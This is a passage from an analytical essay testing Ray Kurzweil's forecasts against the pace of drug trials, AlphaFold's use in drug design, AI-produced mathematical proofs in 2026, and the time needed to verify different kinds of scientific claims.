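Kurzweil's supporters can reply that AI will make researchers abundant. If it gave chip companies the equivalent of a thousand times as many, this would offset the extra difficulty of

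ln(1,000) / ln(1.14) ≈ 53 doublings

which is more than twice as many as the industry managed in those 43 years. Transistors would run into the size of atoms long before that. Falling productivity is therefore a fairly weak objection if AI can do the whole of a researcher's job.

In biology it can't yet do the whole job, because a thousand times as many minds would have to share the same laboratories, mice and patients. Suppose that finding a drug and testing it in the laboratory takes four years, and that human trials and approval take six. If AI did the first part a hundred times faster, the total would be

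4/100 + 6 = 6.04 years

An AI that started on the first day of 2030 would get its first drug to patients in 2036.

Kurzweil's best example of faster progress is Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. The company settled on a design two days after Chinese authorities published the virus's genetic sequence, and a volunteer got the first dose 63 days after that. Most of the time before American regulators authorised the vaccine in December 2020 went on testing and manufacture. The design was quick partly because scientists had spent years studying related viruses and already knew how to hold the crucial protein in the right shape. The main trial was quick because the virus was spreading so fast that 196 of the 30,000 volunteers had fallen ill by late November.

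An Econlib article argues that Kurzweil underestimates a different cause of delay, the US Food and Drug Administration's power to keep drugs off the market. But a doctor who commented on the article put the agency's standard review at about ten months, or six for priority drugs. That is less than a tenth of the decade a drug takes to develop. Most of that decade goes to finding out whether the drug works, which doctors would want to know even if no law required it.

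### What AlphaFold did

Kelly's essay quotes an enthusiast's account of what a superhuman AI would do first. It would solve protein folding in a few hours, email orders to laboratories, and within two days receive proteins that assemble themselves into a nanodevice. AI has since come close to completing the first step, but no such nanodevice has followed. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind, can predict most of those shapes nearly as accurately as a laboratory can measure them. DeepMind released it in 2021, and the number of structures available to biologists grew from about 180,000 to hundreds of millions.

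AlphaFold is good evidence for the technology-first view, because its developers had no full theory of how proteins fold. It is weaker evidence that AI can do without experiments. Kurzweil writes that the first version, in 2018, "dispensed with established human knowledge", like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The comparison is misleading because AlphaGo Zero could produce its own data, since the rules of Go determine who has won. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over half a century, mostly by X-ray crystallography. The program also compares related proteins from many species, so it benefits from the cheap DNA sequencing that Kurzweil often cites.

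No comparable collection exists for the ageing body. Biologists can measure a protein's structure once and store the result, but tracking how a drug affects a whole person over twenty years takes twenty years, and the next person may react differently.

Drug companies use AlphaFold mostly at the beginning of their work. In 2023 researchers at Insilico Medicine and the University of Toronto used it to target a protein linked to liver cancer, starting from AlphaFold's predicted structure because nobody had measured the real one. Within thirty days, after making only seven molecules, they had one that bound to the protein, though weakly. Starting from a prediction can save months. But a company can't learn from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein will help patients, and drugs often fail because it doesn't.

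The early record of AI-designed drugs in general fits this. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of them had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, clearly more than usual. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works against the disease, about 40% passed, much like other drugs, though this sample included only about ten drugs. Still, AI seems to have produced better molecules but not yet to have much improved the choice of what those molecules should target.

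### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, most of them the work of an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports claimed full solutions to 63% of those problems and claimed solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it got a publishable result on roughly one in eleven.

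About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. People have to check the rest, and some have already turned out to be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and thought seven were relevant, and one of those seven had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, but he worries about the unverified ones and wants OpenAI to publish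 the model's failures too.

Lean checks that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the right thing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* gives an example from OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the accompanying paper contain different arguments, though Hansen thinks the code probably solves the mathematical problem.

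The biggest result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. A day later, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says he hasn't yet mastered the mathematics around the proof.

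Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that takes insight, and so of a discovery whose date nobody could predict. They were right about the date, but the proof makes their distinction between grind and insight less clear. Alpöge says that his work with AI ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the checkers could confirm the result without anybody reading them. Where attempts cost little and a machine can recognise a right answer, a company can get new ideas by buying computing power, though it still can't predict which problems it will solve.

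Some problems may have needed more labour rather than a new discovery. On 10 November, five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known forces, has a sound basis. The proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He guesses that the other half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles, is "pretty far off", because AI has no similar groundwork to build on. The mathematician Peter Woit disputes even the first half, pointing out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official prize rules exclude this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results.

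In 2008 Scott Aaronson compared human-level AI with P versus NP because both looked hopelessly far off. When OpenAI released its manuscripts, he wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of the related conjecture VP ≠ VNP, with Lean code. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Aaronson then wrote that for the first time he felt a proof that P and NP differ might not be far away.

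These results are strong evidence against the claim that machines can't make discoveries. Anyone who still doubts that AI could supply the ideas Kurzweil's forecasts need would have to explain how biology or engineering differs from the fields where these results were obtained.

### Research without an answer key

Unlike mathematics, most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to grade AI on open questions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent, a program that can plan and carry out a long task by itself. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

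They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas were much like the authors' own. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on tiny data sets. Reviews from the agents' own tools included many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

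Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had done the work. A rerun of one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Stronger models have come out since, so the particular failures may not last. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much progress in AI depends on open questions like these and how much comes from improving a score that a computer can calculate. If most of it comes from improving such scores, AI could speed up its own development without much better judgement.

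It can also be hard to tell how much an AI contributed to a discovery. According to Scientific American, experts say that two of OpenAI's most exciting earlier results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem and alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. These disputes matter for forecasting because an AI that completes work people have nearly finished will speed up discovery less than one that starts from nothing.

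### How long it takes to check an answer

| What somebody claims | Who or what checks it | Rough time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem, with a formal proof | A proof checker | Hours to a day |
| A faster program or a better chip layout | Tests and simulations | Seconds to weeks |
| A molecule kills a bacterium | Cells in a dish | Days |
| A drug makes mice live longer | Mice | Two to three years |
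| A drug helps people with a disease | Patients | Several years |
| A treatment lets people live 20 years longer | The same people, much later | Decades |

OpenAI's model and the drug industry have similar success rates, roughly one in eleven and one in seven. But Leech and colleagues estimate that each mathematical result took about three hours of computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, while Kurzweil says one set of human trials costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. An AI company can afford thousands of failures, and a wrong proof doesn't hurt anyone.

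A standard formula shows how slow the last kind of check can be. To detect a change in the risk of death, a trial with two equal groups needs about

D = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)²

deaths, where h is the risk in the treated group as a fraction of the risk in the other. (The two constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect.) If a treatment lowers the risk by 10%, h is 0.9 and D is about 2,800. Around 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, so a trial of 30,000 of them would take more than four years. De Grey's version of escape velocity requires a fall of that size every year.

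The same formula favors Kurzweil's forecasts if AI finds a dramatically effective treatment. If a treatment halved the risk of death, a trial would need only about 65 deaths to show the benefit and could do so within a couple of months. Doctors would still have to wait much longer to learn whether the treatment caused cancer ten years later.

A reliable blood test for ageing would save even more time, because researchers could learn within months whether a treatment had slowed ageing. They could then try many treatments and keep the best. Several laboratories sell tests that estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA, but nobody has shown that lowering this estimate makes people live longer. Showing that would require at least one slow trial.

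Simulated patients already work in one part of medicine, the testing of artificial pancreases. These devices measure a patient's glucose and respond as a real pancreas would. In a talk transcribed on LifeArchitect's page *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says that he has diabetes and wears one. In 2008 American regulators accepted a computer model of 300 virtual patients, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, in place of animal tests for such devices. This was possible because physiologists had spent decades measuring how the body handles sugar and insulin, and because the effects of a dose show up within hours. The devices still went through trials in real people. To simulate ageing in the same way, scientists would first need the knowledge that the simulation is supposed to provide.

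### The order in which the forecasts could come true

Human-level AI should come first, as Kurzweil expects, because its developers can do nearly all of their testing on computers. In the waiting-time model, AI would then raise the rate of discovery much more where a computer can check the answer than where researchers have to test it in patients, so it would bring some dates forward more than others.

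The early arrival of human-level AI would help medicine less than a late arrival would hurt it. A drug designed by such an AI on the day it arrived would still have needed years of trials, even if that day had come in 2026. If the AI arrives in 2040, none of the drugs that only it could design will exist before then.

Kurzweil predicts longevity escape velocity too soon after human-level AI for it to depend on that AI's discoveries. Any treatment that adds years to many people's lives by 2032 is probably already in human trials or about to enter them, so people would have found it with the AI of 2026 or earlier. Human-level AI could help in time only if regulators accepted simulated trials almost immediately, and researchers would first have to show that the simulations were right.

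Nanobots in the brain would probably take longer to develop than the first effective drugs against ageing. AI could help most with design, since engineers can simulate a power source or an antenna and test it on a bench. But surgeons and regulators would treat a billion devices in a person's brain as a medical implant, which would require years of trials. Companies also have no factories for making nanobots, while drug companies can already make most new drugs.

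Copied minds will probably come last. AI already does most of the tracing in brain maps and could make the rest of the work much cheaper. However, a computer alone can't determine whether a copy has kept what matters about a person. Neuroscientists would have to compare simulated brains with living ones, starting with worms and flies, and correct the simulations whenever they behaved differently from the living brains.
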